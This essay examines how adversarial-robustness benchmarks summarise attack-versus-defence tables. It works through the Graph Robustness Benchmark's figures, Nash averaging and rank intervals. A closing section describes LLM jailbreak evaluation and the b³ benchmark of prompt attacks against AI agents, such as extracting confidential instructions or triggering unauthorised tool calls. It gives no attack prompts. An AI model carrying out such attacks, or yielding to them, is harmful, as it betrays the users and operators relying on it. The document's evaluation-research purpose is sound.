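PGD and FGSM are almost the same attack in GRB's grb-aminer table. On the full test set, their results differ by at most 0.02 points for any of the ten models. FGSM usually takes a single step, but the GRB team used a version that takes many, as PGD does. According to the appendix of *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, both attacks took 5,000 steps of the same size, were optimised against the same kind of stand-in model and had the same limits on injected nodes. The only difference listed there is in the injected nodes' starting features.

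GRB also counts the no-attack row as a sixth attack. Half of a model's average accuracy therefore comes from PGD, its near-duplicate FGSM and the row with no attack, while TDGIA, by far the most damaging attack, supplies one sixth. Removing the no-attack row and then FGSM changes the order of the leading models. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with each model's rank among all ten in brackets:

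| Model | All six rows | Without the no-attack row | Without FGSM as well |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GAT+AT | 67.90 (1) | 67.89 (1) | 67.87 (1) |
| GAT+LN | 65.45 (2) | 64.85 (3) | 64.44 (5) |
| GCN+LN | 65.12 (3) | 64.90 (2) | 64.57 (2) |
| SGCN+LN | 65.02 (4) | 64.69 (5) | 64.47 (4) |
| R-GCN+AT | 64.87 (5) | 64.69 (4) | 64.52 (3) |

GAT+LN falls from second to fifth because it does best under easy conditions. With no attack it scores 68.47%, the highest of the ten models and 2.27 points more than GCN+LN. It also scores 66.50% under FGSM, well above its own average, so a second copy of that result raises its average more than it raises the other models' averages. The four models behind GAT+AT are within 0.14 points of one another in the last column, so small changes to the list can reorder them.

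### How a duplicate changes each score

Suppose a defence has an average accuracy of A over n attacks, and someone adds a copy of an attack under which it scores x. The new average is

A + (x − A) / (n + 1)

When a defence has accuracy x against an attack, duplicating that attack raises the defence's average accuracy if x is above the current average and lowers it if x is below. As the number of copies grows, the average approaches x.

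For the best-three score, the effect of duplicating an attack depends on the attack's position in the defence's sorted list. A copy of the strongest attack takes second place and pushes out the old third result. Two copies and the original fill all three places, so the score equals the worst-case accuracy. Copying the third-strongest attack, or any weaker one, does not change the score.

Under GRB's weighted accuracy, duplicating the strongest attack gives it the two largest weights. In a table of six entries, this raises its share of the total weight from 67% to 83%. Duplicating any attack leaves worst-case accuracy and per-input worst-case accuracy unchanged.

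TAGCN+AT shows the size of these effects. All figures are in per cent:

| Entries | Average | Best-three | Weighted | Worst-case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The six in GRB's table | 64.53 | 62.44 | 59.82 | 57.24 |
| With a copy of TDGIA | 63.49 | 59.42 | 58.64 | 57.24 |
| With a copy of SPEIT | 64.42 | 61.59 | 59.72 | 57.24 |
| With a copy of FGSM | 64.79 | 62.44 | 59.91 | 57.24 |

Adding a copy of TDGIA lowers the best-three score the most, by three points. Weighted accuracy falls by only 1.2 points because TDGIA already had most of the weight.

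Duplicating one attack can also change the ranking. If the TDGIA row appeared twice, R-GCN+AT would rise from fifth to second on average accuracy. R-GCN would move ahead of GCN+LN on best-three accuracy, making the best-three ranking identical to GRB's weighted ranking.

Weak attacks can distort the average just as much. Adding three attacks that do no damage would raise plain GAT from seventh to third. A benchmark that accepts outside submissions and publishes a plain average is therefore open to manipulation. Its ranking can also shift without anyone intending it, if several teams submit small variations on one popular method.

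When the list of attacks is long, duplicating one attack has little effect on the average, but it can still change the best-three and weighted scores a lot. In the NIPS 2017 competition, one attack cut TSAIL's accuracy to 11.8%. Duplicating that attack would have lowered TSAIL's average over 145 attacks by only 0.6 points. But the attack and its copy would have taken two of the three places in a best-three score, and their combined share of GRB's weights would have been 76%, up from 61% for the attack alone.

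### What happens when a stronger attack arrives?

A new attack that works differently from the old ones adds information, and a ranking should reflect it. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* states that its metric is not fixed, that rankings will change as more powerful attacks appear, and that it is reasonable for less effective attacks to matter less.

Removing TDGIA from the table shows how much one strong attack can change. Both columns below use GRB's weights and, like GRB, include the no-attack row. Ranks among the ten models are in brackets:

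| Model | Weighted accuracy without TDGIA (%) | Weighted accuracy with TDGIA (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GAT+AT | 67.80 (1) | 67.74 (1) |
| GCN+LN | 65.72 (2) | 62.18 (5) |
| GAT | 64.45 (6) | 59.37 (10) |
| R-GCN+AT | 64.42 (7) | 63.96 (2) |
| R-GCN | 64.29 (8) | 62.80 (4) |

Without TDGIA, R-GCN would rank below plain GAT instead of six places above it. GRB's weighted accuracy responds as its designers intended, because a new strongest attack immediately gets the largest weight. The plain average responds much more slowly, since every old attack keeps as much weight as the new one.

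The drawback is that scores from different dates are not comparable. GCN+LN's weighted accuracy falls by 3.5 points between the two columns, although the model has not changed. Someone who compared its old score of 65.72% with R-GCN+AT's new score of 63.96% would conclude that GCN+LN was better, but R-GCN+AT leads by 1.8 points when both scores include TDGIA.

An upward trend can also mislead, because adding a weak attack can raise a defence's average and weighted accuracy, as the copy of FGSM did for TAGCN+AT. A new attack can never raise its worst-case accuracy or best-three score. GRB's published tables show only the top five attacks, so adding one may also remove another. To measure progress between two dates, a benchmark's operators need to test the old and new defences against the same list of attacks. Publishing the individual results, as GRB does, at least lets readers recalculate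 the scores using only the attacks that both versions of the list include.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed a way to stop exact duplicates from affecting a ranking. Their method, Nash averaging, calculates the weights from the results themselves. They designed it for computer programs, or agents, that either compete with each other or attempt a set of tasks. For an attack-versus-defence table, the agents are the defences and the tasks are the attacks. The calculation has three steps:

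1. Treat the table as a game in which one player picks a defence and the other picks an attack. The defender wants high accuracy and the attacker wants low accuracy, so one side's gain is the other's loss (a zero-sum game). Either player may choose at random, with any probabilities.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of choices that neither player can improve on alone. If there are several, use the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly.
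3. Score each defence by its average accuracy, using the attacker's equilibrium probabilities as weights. Score each attack in the same way against the defender's equilibrium choice.

In the original version, each player chooses both an agent and a task. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues proved in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) that the simpler game described here gives the same result.

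An example from Balduzzi and colleagues shows the problem that the method addresses. Three agents attempt three tasks, and then someone adds a fourth task that is a minor variant of the third. The last column applies Nash averaging to their figures:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Variant of task 3 | Average of three | Average of four | Nash average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86 | 83.75 | 85.06 |
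| Agent B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 84.75 | 85.00 |
| Agent C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84 | 87.50 | 85.06 |

The variant reverses the plain ranking, moving C from last to first, but doesn't change the Nash averages. In equilibrium, task 1 has about 70% of the weight and task 3 about 30%. With those weights, A and C both average 85.06 and B averages 85.00, so the player choosing agents cannot do better than 85.06. That player can guarantee 85.06 by choosing A about 61% of the time and C the rest. The variant gets no weight because it would give the opposing player a slightly worse result against this mixture than task 3 does.

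If the fourth task were an exact copy of task 3, the two would split the 30% equally and every agent's score would again stay the same. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that this always holds for exact copies. They argue that evaluators can therefore include every available task without worrying about redundancy.

### What Nash averaging does to GRB's table

In GRB's table, the equilibrium pairs a single attack, TDGIA, with a single defence, GAT+AT, at an accuracy of 67.69%. Neither side has a reason to switch, because GAT+AT has the highest accuracy of any model under TDGIA, and TDGIA reduces GAT+AT's accuracy more than any other attack does.

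Nash averaging therefore puts all the weight on TDGIA, so each defence's Nash average is its accuracy under that attack. This ranks the defences in the same order as GRB's weighted accuracy. The Nash average also equals each defence's worst-case accuracy, because TDGIA is the most damaging attack on all ten models. The two scores can differ in other tables, because worst-case accuracy uses each defence's own worst attack, while Nash averaging applies the same attack weights to every defence.

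The duplicate and the no-attack row no longer matter, but the result depends on a very small difference. GAT+AT scores 67.69% (±0.03) under TDGIA and 67.72% (±0.04) under random injection. If it had scored 67.68% under random injection, all the weight would have moved to that attack. Plain GAT would then have risen from tenth to fourth, and R-GCN+AT would have fallen from second to seventh. On GRB's "hard" test set, all the weight does fall on random injection, which gives GAT+AT a score of 75.75%.

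This happens because GAT+AT resists all the attacks about equally well, so tiny differences decide which one lowers its accuracy most. Without GAT+AT, the equilibrium would be TDGIA against R-GCN+AT, and no other attack would come within 0.4 points of replacing TDGIA. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the equilibrium weights can jump after a slight change in the data. They prove only that the old choices remain nearly unbeatable after such a change, which is a weaker kind of stability.

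The attack ranking is even stranger, because each attack's score is its result against GAT+AT. Random injection is the second-strongest attack on this measure, and the no-attack row, at 67.93%, ranks slightly stronger than FGSM, PGD and SPEIT.

### Objections to Nash averaging

Its inventors list several limits. The method depends on the agents and tasks in the data, so it can't detect an important difference between two tasks if none of the agents respond to it. Users can't choose the weights, though they may have good reason to disagree with them. The inventors also call the method "a harsh master" because it always evaluates from an opponent's viewpoint.

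Lanctot and colleagues show that very few tasks may decide the result. When they applied Nash averaging to eight game-playing programs on 54 Atari games, only four games received any weight. On AgentBench, a test of 25 language models on eight tasks, two tasks received all the weight. About 87% of it went to online shopping, the only task on which GPT-4 did not come first, so GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo for first place.

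This objection is weaker for attacks than for Atari games, because a real attacker chooses which attack to use and can ignore the weak ones, while no opponent chooses which game a program plays. But the equilibrium attacker prepares for the strongest defence in the table. That may be sensible for an attacker who doesn't know which defence the target uses, but one who knows that the target is a plain GAT has no reason to consider GAT+AT.

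Losing control over the weights is a more serious problem for an operator who wants to weight each attack by how often it occurs. Nash averaging doesn't accept such weights, and adding extra copies of the common attacks would not help, because the method is designed to ignore duplicates.

### Can a new defence reorder the old ones?

Lanctot and colleagues also found that adding agents can change the task weights. When they added scores from a human player and from a program that moves at random, the weight was again on four Atari games, but only Breakout was among the original four. A program called DUEL, which had tied for first place with three others, was no longer in the tie, although none of the four programs' results had changed.

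In voting theory, independence of irrelevant alternatives is the principle that whether A ranks above B should not depend on whether C is also a candidate. In an attack-versus-defence table, the defences are the candidates and the attacks are the voters. GRB's three scores and worst-case accuracy all satisfy the principle, because each uses only the defence's own column. Adding a defence therefore cannot reorder the others, as long as the list of attacks stays the same.

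Scores based on ranks can reverse the order of two defences when a third is added. This can happen if a benchmark ranks the defences separately under each attack and then averages the ranks. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem with language models ranked by accuracy, speed and output length on a history exam. Among 15 models, Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all of them, put GPT-3.5 fourth and Claude 3 Opus fifth. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude 3 Opus's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's. The researchers found reversals of this kind in 44 of 57 exam subjects.

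Adding an attack adds a voter, which may legitimately change the result. It is an open question whether a duplicate should count as one voter or two. Balduzzi and colleagues want duplicates to make no difference. Lanctot and colleagues disagree, because if a method ignores repeated tasks, evaluators can't mark one as more important.

One proposal is to use ordinary voting methods instead, with tasks as the voters and agents as the candidates. Several of these methods stop duplicate agents from affecting the outcome. One of them, maximal lotteries, also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. For every pair of agents, it counts how many tasks rank each one higher, then solves a game based on the margins. Voting also works when the scores are in different units, such as seconds and points.

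None of this removes the effect of duplicate attacks. If each row in GRB's table counts as one vote, GAT+LN beats GCN+LN by four votes to two. Without the no-attack row and FGSM, the vote is tied at two each. Voting also discards the size of each lead, which is useful information here because every cell is already a percentage of correct answers. GAT+LN's lead of 0.27 points under PGD counts as much as GCN+LN's lead of 1.49 points under SPEIT.

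### Deviation Ratings

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea behind Nash averaging to games with more than two players, where one player's gain need not be another's loss. Such games can have many separate Nash equilibria, with no obvious way to choose between them. The paper uses a broader kind of equilibrium, a joint plan for all the players from which nobody expects to gain by switching to one fixed choice.

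They then look for the plan that makes switching least attractive. The calculation minimises the largest expected gain from switching, fixes the ratings of the choices that set this limit, and repeats the process for the rest. Each choice's rating is the change in payoff a player would expect from switching to it, so no rating is above zero. Adding exact copies of a choice does not change the ratings.

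Marris and colleagues show that, for an ordinary two-player table, the ratings equal Nash averages minus a constant, so the ranking is the same as under Nash averaging. In GRB's table the constant is 67.69, so GAT+AT gets 0, R-GCN+AT gets −4.07 and GAT gets −11.06.

Marris and colleagues tried a new three-player game on LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks for language models. Two players each choose a model and try to outscore the other, while a third chooses the task. The third player's reward is the gap between the two models' scores, so it favours tasks that separate strong models rather than tasks that are merely difficult. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first place, and each was especially good at some tasks.

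The same design could compare two defences under a chosen attack. Suppose one attack reduces every defence to exactly 5% accuracy. Nash averaging would give that attack all the weight and rate the defences equal. In the three-player game, choosing it would score zero because it shows no difference between the defences. The game would help a researcher who wants to know how the defences differ, but an operator would still need the 5% figure to know how badly they all fail.

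### What counts as a duplicate?

The guarantees of Nash averaging and Deviation Ratings cover only exact copies. PGD and FGSM are not exact copies of each other, and in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) point out that such guarantees can fail when a copy contains even a little noise. They propose that the evaluator choose a measure of how different any two tasks are, then divide the weight so that similar tasks share it.

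One weighting approach requires every task to keep some weight, unlike Nash averaging. Nearly identical tasks must get nearly equal weights, and a small change to a task must not change its weight much. Adding a near-copy should take weight only from tasks close to it.

In GRB's table, the simplest version would give PGD and FGSM half the usual weight each. Without the no-attack row, this ranks the models by average accuracy in the same order as dropping FGSM does, with GAT+LN fifth. But RND's results are also within 1.05 points of PGD's for every model. If RND, PGD and FGSM all shared one weight, R-GCN+AT would be second and GAT+LN would fall to sixth.

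The evaluator must therefore decide how similar two attacks have to be before they share a weight, and Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the choice of similarity measure to the user. A measure based on results would rate random injection and PGD as similar, while one based on how the attacks work would rate them as different, since only PGD uses a stand-in model. Similarity in results can also vary between datasets. PGD and FGSM differ by up to 0.6 points on grb-cora, the smallest of GRB's five datasets, compared with 0.02 on grb-aminer.

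## How can one tell whether a difference in rank is real?

One defence can rank above another because of random error in a few cells or because of the weights in the summary score. Repeating the attacks reduces random error but cannot settle a disagreement about weights, so the two problems need separate checks.

### How much error reaches each score?

The standard error of a result is its typical distance from the true value, meaning the average that endless repeats would give. Suppose that the errors in a defence's cells are independent and too small to change the order of its results. The standard error of its summary score is then

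√(w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + … + wₙ²σₙ²)

where σᵢ is the standard error of the result at position i and wᵢ is its weight. For six results that all have standard error σ, this gives about 0.41σ for average accuracy, 0.58σ for the best-three score, 0.70σ for GRB's weighted accuracy and σ for worst-case accuracy. GRB's weighted accuracy uses all six results but is about as noisy as a plain average of two.

Noise varies between the cells of GRB's grb-aminer table. TAGCN+AT's accuracy under TDGIA has an error bar of 5.04 points, while the error bars on its other five results are at most 0.06. TDGIA has a weight of one sixth in the average, so the average's error bar should be 5.04/6 = 0.84. TDGIA's weight in the weighted score is 0.67, so that score's error bar should be 0.67 × 5.04 = 3.38. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* reports both figures.

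TAGCN+AT's lead over plain GAT on weighted accuracy, 59.82% to 59.37%, is tiny beside these error bars. They appear to be standard deviations over the ten runs of each attack, in which case the mean of the ten is about three times (√10) as precise as a single run. The standard errors of the two scores are then 1.07 and 1.43 points, and the standard error of the difference is

√(1.07² + 1.43²) ≈ 1.79

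The lead is a quarter of one standard error, so it shows nothing about which model is better.

A noisier score can still give stronger evidence of a real difference if the gap between defences grows proportionally more than the noise. R-GCN+AT leads TAGCN+AT by 0.34 points on average accuracy, or about 1.3 standard errors, and by 4.14 points on weighted accuracy, or about 3.9 standard errors.

GRB's error bars cover only the random choices made while running the attacks. Every result in the no-attack row has an error bar of zero, so GRB must have tested a single trained copy of each model. Another copy, trained from a different random start, might do better or worse, and the table doesn't show by how much.

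The choice of test nodes also adds error. The full grb-aminer test set has about 198,000 nodes, so an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 0.11 points if the nodes are independent. That is larger than most of the printed error bars, and linked papers may share mistakes, which would increase the standard error. On grb-cora, the smallest dataset, the test set has only 804 nodes, and the standard error is about 1.3 points at 85% accuracy. GRB ranks R-GCN+AT above GAT+AT on grb-cora, although the two never differ by more than 0.41 points, or about three papers, under any of the five attacks.

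### Why is the lowest result biased downward?

Suppose two attacks each leave a model with a true accuracy of 60%, and each measurement is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. The lower of the two results is 61% only if both measurements are too high, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is 59%. On average the lower result is 59.5%, half a point below the true accuracy, even though neither measurement is biased.

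The lowest result tends to be too low, and this bias grows with the number of attacks. If all the attacks are equally strong and the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the lowest of five results is on average 1.16σ too low. The bias rises to 1.54σ for ten results and 2.25σ for 50. Adding more attacks of the same strength to a benchmark can therefore lower its worst-case scores. Even rerunning an attack with new random choices can lower them, though adding an exact copy cannot.

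Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, study the mirror image of this problem, in which someone reports the best of M noisy scores and so overstates it. They proved that with independent errors the bias is never more than

√((M − 1)/(2M)) × √V

where V is the sum of the M variances (squared standard errors). The same limit applies to the lowest result. For six equally noisy cells it is 1.58σ, whatever the distribution of the errors, compared with 1.27σ for normal errors and equally strong attacks.

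Scores that give more weight to low results have part of the same bias. With six equally strong attacks and normal errors, the best-three score is on average 0.70σ too low and GRB's weighted accuracy 0.92σ too low. The plain average doesn't have this bias because it gives every result the same weight.

The bias is small if one attack is clearly the strongest, since errors then rarely change which result is lowest. For example, TAGCN+AT's mean result under TDGIA is 6.5 points below its next-lowest result. GAT+AT's two lowest results are only 0.03 points apart, but their errors are just as small. The bias therefore barely affects GRB's ranking on grb-aminer. It matters more in a benchmark with a small test set and many attacks of similar strength.

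Differences in rank are more reliable when every attack is tested on the same items, because an unusually hard set then lowers all the results together. Viakhirev and colleagues measured a similar effect when choosing the best of eight versions of a language model with a total budget of 64 exam questions. When all eight versions answered the same 64 questions, the winner's score was 3.1 points too high on average. When each version answered eight different questions, the winner's score was 18.9 points too high, partly because eight questions give an imprecise estimate of accuracy. Using the same items does not remove the error caused by random choices within each attack.

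Averaging each attack's ten runs before taking the lowest average reduces the bias for six equally strong attacks from 1.27σ to 0.40σ. Taking the lowest result in each run and then averaging these minimums leaves the bias at 1.27σ, however many runs there are.

One can also use five runs to find the most damaging attack and the other five to measure the accuracy it leaves. This tends to give a figure that is too high, because the attack chosen from the first five runs is sometimes not the most damaging one. The ordinary minimum tends to be too low, so on average the true worst case lies between the two.

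### How can a benchmark put an interval on a rank?

A rank interval gives the range of ranks that a defence could plausibly have, given the errors in the scores. The simplest way to get one is the bootstrap, which imitates new data by resampling the old. For a table with ten runs per attack, it has four steps:

1. For each attack, draw ten runs at random from its ten, allowing repeats. If every model faced the same injected nodes in a given run, use the same draw for all the models.
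2. Average the drawn runs in each cell, then calculate the summary scores and rank the defences.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. For each defence, report the range that contains the middle 95% of its ranks.

Rank intervals computed by resampling are often too narrow when defences are close. Suppose ten defences are equally good. Any of them could hold any rank, so each interval should run from 1 to 10. But one defence will have come first in the original data by luck, and because the resamples are drawn from those data, it will stay near the top in most of them.

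Hall and Miller (2009) proved in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* that the standard method can fail in this way even with large samples. They remedy this by drawing smaller samples, such as four runs out of ten, so that near-ties change places more often. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) advises against bootstrap rank intervals because the differences between institutions are usually small. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) report in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* that, in simulated leaderboards with tied models, bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, versus 98% for intervals based on pairwise comparisons of the models.

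Resampling also worsens the bias of the minimum, because each resample adds new noise to the noise already in the data. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show how serious this can be in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, which is about how much a model's accuracy varies between groups of people. They simulated 100 groups with the same true accuracy, so the true variance between groups was zero. In 1,000 simulations, none of the ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals contained zero.

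The pairwise method is safer. *csranks*, by Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), describes a version that they built into a statistics package:

1. Calculate the difference between each pair of scores and its standard error.
2. Choose how many standard errors a lead must exceed to count as clear. The package finds this threshold by simulating how large the largest lead would be from noise alone.
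3. For each defence, count the rivals that are clearly better and those that are clearly worse.
4. The best rank the defence could have is one plus the number of clearly better rivals. The worst is the total number of defences minus the number of clearly worse ones.

GRB's published figures are enough for a rough version. Ten models make 45 pairs. To keep the chance of any false claim at about 5%, each pair can have only a 45th of that, which with ten runs means a lead of about 4.7 standard errors. The calculation below uses that threshold and assumes that the errors are normal and independent between models:

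| Model | Weighted accuracy (%) | Standard error | GRB's rank | Rank interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GAT+AT | 67.74 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| R-GCN+AT | 63.96 | 0.07 | 2 | 2–4 |
| R-GCN | 62.80 | 0.05 | 4 | 4–8 |
| GCN+LN | 62.18 | 0.31 | 5 | 3–10 |
| TAGCN+AT | 59.82 | 1.07 | 9 | 2–10 |
| GAT | 59.37 | 1.43 | 10 | 2–10 |

Only GAT+AT's first place is certain. No other model is clearly better than TAGCN+AT or GAT, so each of those two could rank anywhere from second place to last place. If the averages and spreads stayed the same, 20 more runs would place both below the top four. One run of TDGIA on this test set takes a little over an hour.

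### What should count as a repeat?

Rank intervals also depend on what the researcher assumes would vary if the test were repeated. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) ranked 15 language models on MMLU, an exam with 57 subjects, using 100 differently worded prompts. The models were clearly distinguishable when they treated every answer as a separate observation. When they instead treated the subjects as a sample from a larger set of possible subjects, the average scores stayed the same but the intervals overlapped, and three models could have been fourth from the top.

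The uncertainty in a difference between two defences depends on whether the comparison is meant to cover new runs of the same attacks or new attacks. Over GRB's five real attacks, GAT+LN's average accuracy is 0.15 points higher than R-GCN+AT's. For new runs of the same five attacks, the standard error of this lead is about 0.10 points. But GAT+LN is 3.93 points behind under TDGIA and 2.56 points ahead under random injection. If the five attacks were a random sample of possible attacks, the standard error would be about 1.10 points.

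Real attacks are not a random sample, since researchers build on each other's methods and attackers choose what works, so the larger figure is only a rough guide. It does show that an error bar based on repeated runs is of little use for predicting how the two models would compare under a sixth attack.

A lead can also be real but too small to matter. SGCN+LN's weighted accuracy is 0.39 points higher than R-GCN's, which is almost seven standard errors. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting an indifference margin in advance and testing whether the lead exceeds it. With a margin of half a point, SGCN+LN would not count as better.

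### A test that covers every choice of weights

If we ignore random error in the cells, a simple test shows whether the choice of weights can reverse the order of two defences. The test doesn't require trying any particular weights.

Sort each defence's results from lowest to highest and form running totals. The first total is the lowest result, the second is the sum of the lowest two, and so on:

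Sₖ = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ

Average accuracy, the best-three score, GRB's weighted accuracy and worst-case accuracy all use weights that are never negative, add up to 1 and never increase down the list. Defence A scores at least as high as defence B on every summary score with such weights exactly when none of A's running totals is lower than B's.

The proof starts by rewriting the weighted score in terms of running totals:

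w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ = (w₁ − w₂)S₁ + (w₂ − w₃)S₂ + … + (wₙ₋₁ − wₙ)Sₙ₋₁ + wₙSₙ

To see that the two sides are equal, take any result sᵢ. It is part of Sᵢ and every later running total, so on the right-hand side it is multiplied by

(wᵢ − wᵢ₊₁) + (wᵢ₊₁ − wᵢ₊₂) + … + (wₙ₋₁ − wₙ) + wₙ

Everything cancels except wᵢ, which is its weight on the left.

The weights never increase and are never negative, so each running total is multiplied by zero or a positive number. If each of A's running totals is at least as high as B's corresponding total, A's score must therefore be at least as high as B's.

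For the other direction, suppose that A's running total is lower than B's at some position k. The weights may be set to 1/k for each of the first k results and zero for the rest, which makes each defence's score equal to Sₖ/k, the mean of its worst k results. A's score is then lower than B's, so a single lower running total is enough for some allowed summary to rank A below B.

Economists call this comparison generalized Lorenz dominance. Perny and Spanjaard (2012) use it in *An Axiomatic Approach to Robustness in Search Problems with Multiple Scenarios* to choose routes whose costs depend on traffic. One route costs 13 in one scenario and 5 in the other, and another costs 11 and 6. Costs are sorted from highest to lowest, and lower running totals are better. The running totals are 13 and 18 for the first route and 11 and 17 for the second, so the second route passes even though it costs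 more in one scenario. The test is equivalent to second-order stochastic dominance, a standard way to compare risky prospects, as Giovagnoli and Wynn (2011) note in *(U,V)-ordering and a duality theorem for risk aversion and Lorenz-type orderings*.

### Which GRB defences pass?

Dividing each running total by k gives the mean of the worst k results, which is easier to read and leads to the same conclusions. Here are five of the ten models, in per cent:

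| Worst results averaged | GAT+AT | R-GCN+AT | GCN+LN | GAT+LN | TAGCN+AT |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 67.69 | 63.62 | 60.38 | 59.69 | 57.24 |
| 2 | 67.71 | 63.84 | 62.95 | 61.86 | 60.51 |
| 3 | 67.78 | 64.22 | 64.02 | 63.40 | 62.44 |
| 4 | 67.84 | 64.52 | 64.57 | 64.18 | 63.42 |
| 5 | 67.87 | 64.69 | 64.90 | 64.85 | 64.02 |
| 6 | 67.90 | 64.87 | 65.12 | 65.45 | 64.53 |

GAT+AT passes the test against all nine other models. R-GCN+AT has a higher average than GAT+LN over the worst one to four results, but GAT+LN has the higher average over the worst five or six, so neither is better under every choice of weights.

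The table also shows how much weight easy conditions must get for GAT+LN to rank higher. With weights proportional to 1/iᵖ, R-GCN+AT leads once p is above about 0.4, well below the value of 2 that GRB uses. Most of GAT+LN's final lead comes from the sixth result, which for both models is accuracy without an attack.

Of the 45 pairs among the ten models, 31 have the same winner under every allowed choice of weights. The other 14 are the pairs that average accuracy and GRB's weighted accuracy rank in opposite orders. Without the no-attack row, four more pairs have a consistent winner. In one of these, R-GCN beats plain GAT.

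A defence can pass without being more accurate in most rows. GCN+LN is less accurate than TAGCN+AT under random injection, PGD and FGSM, and with no attack, but it passes because its leads under TDGIA and SPEIT are larger than those four deficits combined.

The test doesn't cover fixed weights for particular attacks, so TAGCN+AT could still rank higher for an operator who mostly faces random injection. A defence is sure to rank at least as high as another under all fixed weights only if it does at least as well in every row.

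Passing doesn't show that a lead is larger than the noise, either. TAGCN+AT passes against GAT because its running totals are higher at all six positions, but its lead on the lowest result is 0.61 points, with a standard error of about 2.7. The choice of weights doesn't affect their order in this table, but another ten runs could easily reverse that order.

### A short checking procedure

These checks need little extra computing once the benchmark has run:

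1. **Publish every cell, with the result of each run.** State which runs used the same injected nodes and whether anyone retrained the models. Readers can then calculate the error in any score and compare models run by run.
2. **Plot the mean of the worst k results against k for each defence.** The curve starts at worst-case accuracy and ends at average accuracy, with the best-three score at k = 3. If two curves never cross, no allowed weights can reverse the order of the two defences.
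3. **Drop each attack in turn and draw the curves again.** GAT+AT stays above all nine rivals whichever row is missing. R-GCN+AT passes against TAGCN+AT on the full table, but their curves cross without TDGIA, so that result depends on one attack.
4. **Report a rank interval for each defence.** Base it on pairwise comparisons, and state what counts as a repeat and how small a difference is too small to matter. Ordinary intervals are valid for a single look at the results. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) offers intervals that remain valid when people check a leaderboard repeatedly while the evaluation is still running.

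## Does the choice of summary matter for language-model defences?

The choice of summary can matter a great deal. Two recent studies of language models recalculated their rankings using a worst case instead of an average. One compared 34 models and reported no effect on the ranking. The other compared defences, and the same method stayed first but most of the order below it changed.

### What replaces accuracy?

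A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. Studies of jailbreaks usually report an attack success rate, which *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) defines as the share of attack prompts that succeed. Other studies have a separate model grade each response for harm on a scale from 0 to 1.

Lower is better for the defence on both measures, so its worst case is its highest result. For the best-three and weighted scores, the results are sorted from highest to lowest. Subtracting a success rate from 100% gives a figure that works like robust accuracy, so the formulas need no other change.

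Some studies instead report how far a defence reduces the success rate. For defences on the same model, the average reduction always gives the same ranking as the average remaining success rate, but the worst cases may rank them differently. Suppose two attacks succeed 90% and 20% of the time without a defence. Defence A lowers these rates to 30% and 18%, and Defence B lowers them to 40% and 5%. A has the better worst case by remaining success rate (30% against 40%), but B has the better one by reduction (15 points against 2).

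Deciding whether an attack succeeded is also harder than checking a class label. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, compared two ways of detecting refusals in 500 responses from one defended model. They counted 492 responses as compliance when they searched for common refusal phrases, and 314 when they used a language model as judge. Most of the disagreements were over evasive replies, such as claims not to understand the question, which contained none of the refusal phrases but gave no help.

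### The b³ benchmark

The b³ benchmark tests language models as the core of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with tools such as email or web search. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) describes ten invented applications, including a travel planner and a code reviewer. Each application has three versions, giving 30 scenarios in total. One version has minimal security instructions, one has stronger instructions, and in the third the same model also checks the output.

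The researchers collected 194,331 attacks through an online game and chose 210 of the most successful, 21 for each application. They ran each attack five times on all three versions of its application, which gives 3,150 results per model. Each result is a score from 0 to 1 for how far the attack achieved its goal. A model's vulnerability score is the average over attacks and scenarios.

To test whether using the average mattered, Bazinska and colleagues also ranked the models by the single most successful attack in each scenario. They report that the aggregation method had no impact on the ranking, but they show the rank correlation for this change only in a chart, without its value, so neighbouring models may still have swapped places.

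This is a milder change than using the worst result in the whole table, because the score still averages over scenarios. A model that fails completely in one scenario can offset that with good results in the other 29. The researchers found that the best and worst models differ with the type of task under attack, such as revealing confidential instructions or making an unauthorised tool call, so taking the maximum over task types might change the ranking more.

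The result also mainly concerns models rather than defences, because b³ does not compare a range of competing defences on the same model. The three versions of each application do include simple defences, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most secure model in all three.

Attacks that need several steps require yet another summary. Bazinska and colleagues suggest scoring each step separately and taking the lowest score as a lower bound on the risk, since other routes to the same goal may exist. For any one route, however, the lowest score is an upper bound. If three steps succeed 80%, 50% and 50% of the time once the earlier ones have worked, the whole attack succeeds 20% of the time, which is below the lowest score of 50%.

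### The INSEP comparison

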